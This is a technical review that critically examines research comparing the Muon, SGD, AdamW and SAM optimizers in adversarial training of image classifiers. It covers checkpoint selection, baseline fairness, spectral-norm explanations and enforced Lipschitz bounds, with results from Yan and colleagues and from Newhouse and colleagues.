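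Stopping early preserves robustness but gives up some standard accuracy. On WRN-34-10, Muon's standard accuracy rose from 83.2% at the best checkpoint to 86.0% at the last, and SGD's rose from 80.0% to 82.5%.

Yan and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by ℓ∞ robustness on a small validation set, even for networks trained against other attacks, which distorts some comparisons. For SGD on WRN-34-10 with ℓ1 training, this selected a checkpoint with 47.6% standard accuracy and 33.3% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, while the last checkpoint of the same run had 83.9% and 51.0%. As a result, AdamW appears to beat SGD by 13 points against ℓ1 attacks at the "best" checkpoints, but SGD is ahead at the last ones.

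### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This resembles adversarial training, but SAM perturbs the weights instead of the input.

Yan and colleagues compared SAM with Muon on two networks. Each cell gives robust accuracy at the best and last checkpoints, measured against the attack used in training.

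| Network | Attack norm | SAM | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ∞ | 46.1% / 46.2% | 46.7% / 43.8% |
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ1 | 57.6% / 57.7% | 53.6% / 58.2% |
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ2 | 67.5% / 67.5% | 68.2% / 68.6% |
| ViT-B | ℓ∞ | 28.1% / 28.5% | 30.4% / 19.9% |
| ViT-B | ℓ1 | 46.2% / 47.2% | 40.9% / 34.8% |
| ViT-B | ℓ2 | 56.0% / 56.3% | 41.0% / 42.6% |

SAM's main advantage is that its robust accuracy against the training attack did not fall between the best and last checkpoints in any row. This makes it attractive to anyone who can't check robustness often during training. On ViT-B, it was also far more robust than Muon against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. But its standard accuracy can be much lower. After ℓ∞ training on ViT-B, SAM's standard accuracy at the last checkpoint was 51.9%, while Muon's was 66.3%.

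SAM needs two gradient computations per step, which would nearly double the time of ordinary training. It adds much less to adversarial training, where constructing the attack takes most of the time. With ten attack steps per batch, the second gradient raises the number of gradient computations from roughly eleven to twelve. On WRN-34-10 with ℓ2 attacks, SAM took 12% longer than Muon. For the same reason, Muon's extra computation per step added only about 1% to SGD's training time on WRN-34-20.

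### Was the comparison with SGD fair?

Muon's lead over SGD on the wide networks depends on a weak SGD baseline. Yan and colleagues' SGD network reached 44.1% robust accuracy on WRN-34-10. Pang and colleagues had reached 52.2% with SGD, 5.5 points above the Muon result, using the same architecture, dataset and attack size. Even their Adam network, at 46.5%, was almost as robust as the Muon network.

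The learning rate is a likely reason that Muon did better than SGD on the wide networks. Yan and colleagues give a single initial value of 1.0 for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, ten times what Pang and colleagues used for SGD. They also lowered it after one third and two thirds of training, whereas Pang and colleagues waited until the last ten epochs. SGD's results fell from 45.8% to 44.1% and then 41.1% as the networks got larger, whereas Pang and colleagues found that the larger network was more robust. This suggests that the SGD settings suited the small network better than the wide ones.

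The learning rate affects each optimizer differently. It fixes the spectral norm of Muon's step, but the length of SGD's step also depends on the gradient. A fair test therefore tunes each optimizer separately and compares the best results. On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues used learning rates of 1.0 for SGD and 0.0001 for Muon and AdamW, and they caution that Muon may need more tuning on that dataset.

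AdamW's results on the transformers are little evidence of its implicit bias, because a failed run can't show which of several well-fitting solutions an optimizer tends to reach. After ℓ∞ training, its best checkpoints had standard accuracies of 17.9% on ViT-B and 17.0% on ViT-L, when guessing would give 10%. Yan and colleagues tried to stabilize training by lowering AdamW's learning rate to 0.00005 and raising its weight decay to 0.02, but this didn't work. The instability under adversarial training is still a useful practical warning, because AdamW is a common choice for ordinary training of vision transformers.

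Yan and colleagues report one result for each setting, without error bars or the number of seeds. Pang and colleagues repeated one of their WRN-34-10 set-ups five times and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in robust accuracy, or 0.24 with a slightly different attack size. If Yan and colleagues' results vary by a similar amount, chance is unlikely to explain Muon's lead of 2.6 points over SGD, but differences in tuning easily could.

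It is also unclear which attack produced the main results. Yan and colleagues describe it as a ten-step attack, but for the three ℓ∞-trained WRN-34-10 networks, the main results and the separately reported AutoAttack results are identical to two decimal places. This would be very unlikely if the attacks differed in strength. The ranking still seems reliable, because Muon also did better than SGD and AdamW on WRN-34-10 under two 100-step attacks.

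### Does Muon work by limiting spectral norms?

Yan and colleagues attribute Muon's robustness to a limit on how far each weight matrix can stretch its input. When Muon's steps are exact, weight decay λ limits this maximum stretch, the matrix's spectral norm, to 1/λ. With λ = 0.0005, the limit is 2,000 per layer, or about 2,200 allowing for approximate steps.

Such a limit could in principle guarantee robustness, because the product of the layers' ceilings bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. For an ℓ2 attack of size ε, the prediction is safe if the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than

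√2 · ε · (product of the ceilings).

For a plain three-layer network with ε = 0.5, the required lead is 5.7 billion. With 34 layers, it is about 10¹¹². No realistic classifier has a lead that large, so the ceiling guarantees nothing in practice. Yan and colleagues agree that it is not a usable certificate and present it as a statement about stability.

The ceiling has little influence on training either. In nine runs covering three optimizers and three networks, the largest spectral norm of any layer stayed between about 1 and 55. A matrix's norm would approach 2,000 only if successive steps kept stretching the matrix in the same direction. If each step raised or lowered a singular value at random, its typical size would settle near √(η/2λ), which is about 32 for a learning rate η of 1.

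Muon and AdamW both put a ceiling on the spectral norm, contrary to what Yan and colleagues suggest. At the common settings, AdamW's steps never exceed 7.3η per weight, so weight decay eventually keeps every weight below about 7.3/λ. The spectral norm of an m × n matrix is then at most 7.3√(mn)/λ, a much higher ceiling than Muon's.

The measured norms don't predict robustness. AdamW had the smallest spectral norms of the three optimizers on PreActResNet-18, where it was the least robust. It had the largest spectral norms on WRN-34-10 and ViT-B.

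The balance between singular values is a better candidate. On PreActResNet-18, Yan and colleagues tracked the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, averaged over layers. It stayed near 5 for Muon and was similar for SGD, but rose to about 50 for AdamW within 30 epochs. Muon and SGD also gave higher robust accuracy than AdamW. But the comparison covers only three optimizers and one network, so many other differences between AdamW and the other two could explain the gap in robust accuracy.

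They also prove that a Muon step lowers the adversarial loss by an amount that depends on the sum of the gradient's singular values, and they link this to Muon's fast early progress. On PreActResNet-18, Muon's robust accuracy against the mixture of attacks was 40–44% after 10 to 15 epochs, compared with 25–35% for SGD, but SGD had caught up by the end of training. The theorem doesn't show that Muon's solution is more robust, because every steepest descent method lowers the loss fastest per unit of its own norm.

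### Training with a tight Lipschitz bound

A limit on spectral norms is more useful when it is close to 1. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced such limits throughout training to control each network's Lipschitz bound, an upper limit on its Lipschitz constant.

Ordinary weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same fraction. Newhouse and colleagues wanted to shrink only the large ones, so after each Muon step they applied two polynomials to the singular values of the weights:

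p₁(s) = s − αs³, then p₂(s) = s + αs³.

The two nearly cancel for small singular values. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 0.5 shrinks by only 0.2%, while a singular value of 1 shrinks by 2.7%. Since the spectral norm of Muon's step is known in advance, the algorithm can set α just large enough to offset the step and keep the matrix's spectral norm below the limit. AdamW's steps have no fixed spectral norm, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

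The robustness test compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, both with about 45% standard accuracy and neither trained adversarially. One was trained using Muon with this constraint and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other was trained using AdamW with weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. Under ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the constrained network's accuracy fell more slowly as the attacks grew stronger. It was less confident on unperturbed images, but its confidence also declined more gradually.

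These bounds use a norm that averages over the entries of a vector instead of adding them up. In the ordinary ℓ2 norm, with 3,072 inputs and 10 scores, they are about 0.87 for the constrained network and 435 for the other. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, measured on the inputs the network receives, can then change the gap between two scores by at most 0.61 in the first network and 307 in the second. It is realistic for the top score to lead the others by 0.61, so the constrained network's robustness can be proven on some images.

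The comparison changes the optimizer and the constraint together, so it doesn't show how much Muon contributes. Newhouse and colleagues tested this better in a larger sweep of 1,600 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers trained on Shakespeare's text. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at a lower Lipschitz bound, both with ordinary weight decay and with a method that rescales each matrix to a fixed spectral norm. They did not measure accuracy under attack in this sweep.

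Tight Lipschitz bounds substantially reduce accuracy in larger models. Newhouse and colleagues trained a language model with 145 million weights and a Lipschitz bound of 10, and it predicted 21.2% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. When they loosened the limits enough to match that accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. In practice, the model behaved far more mildly than this bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.
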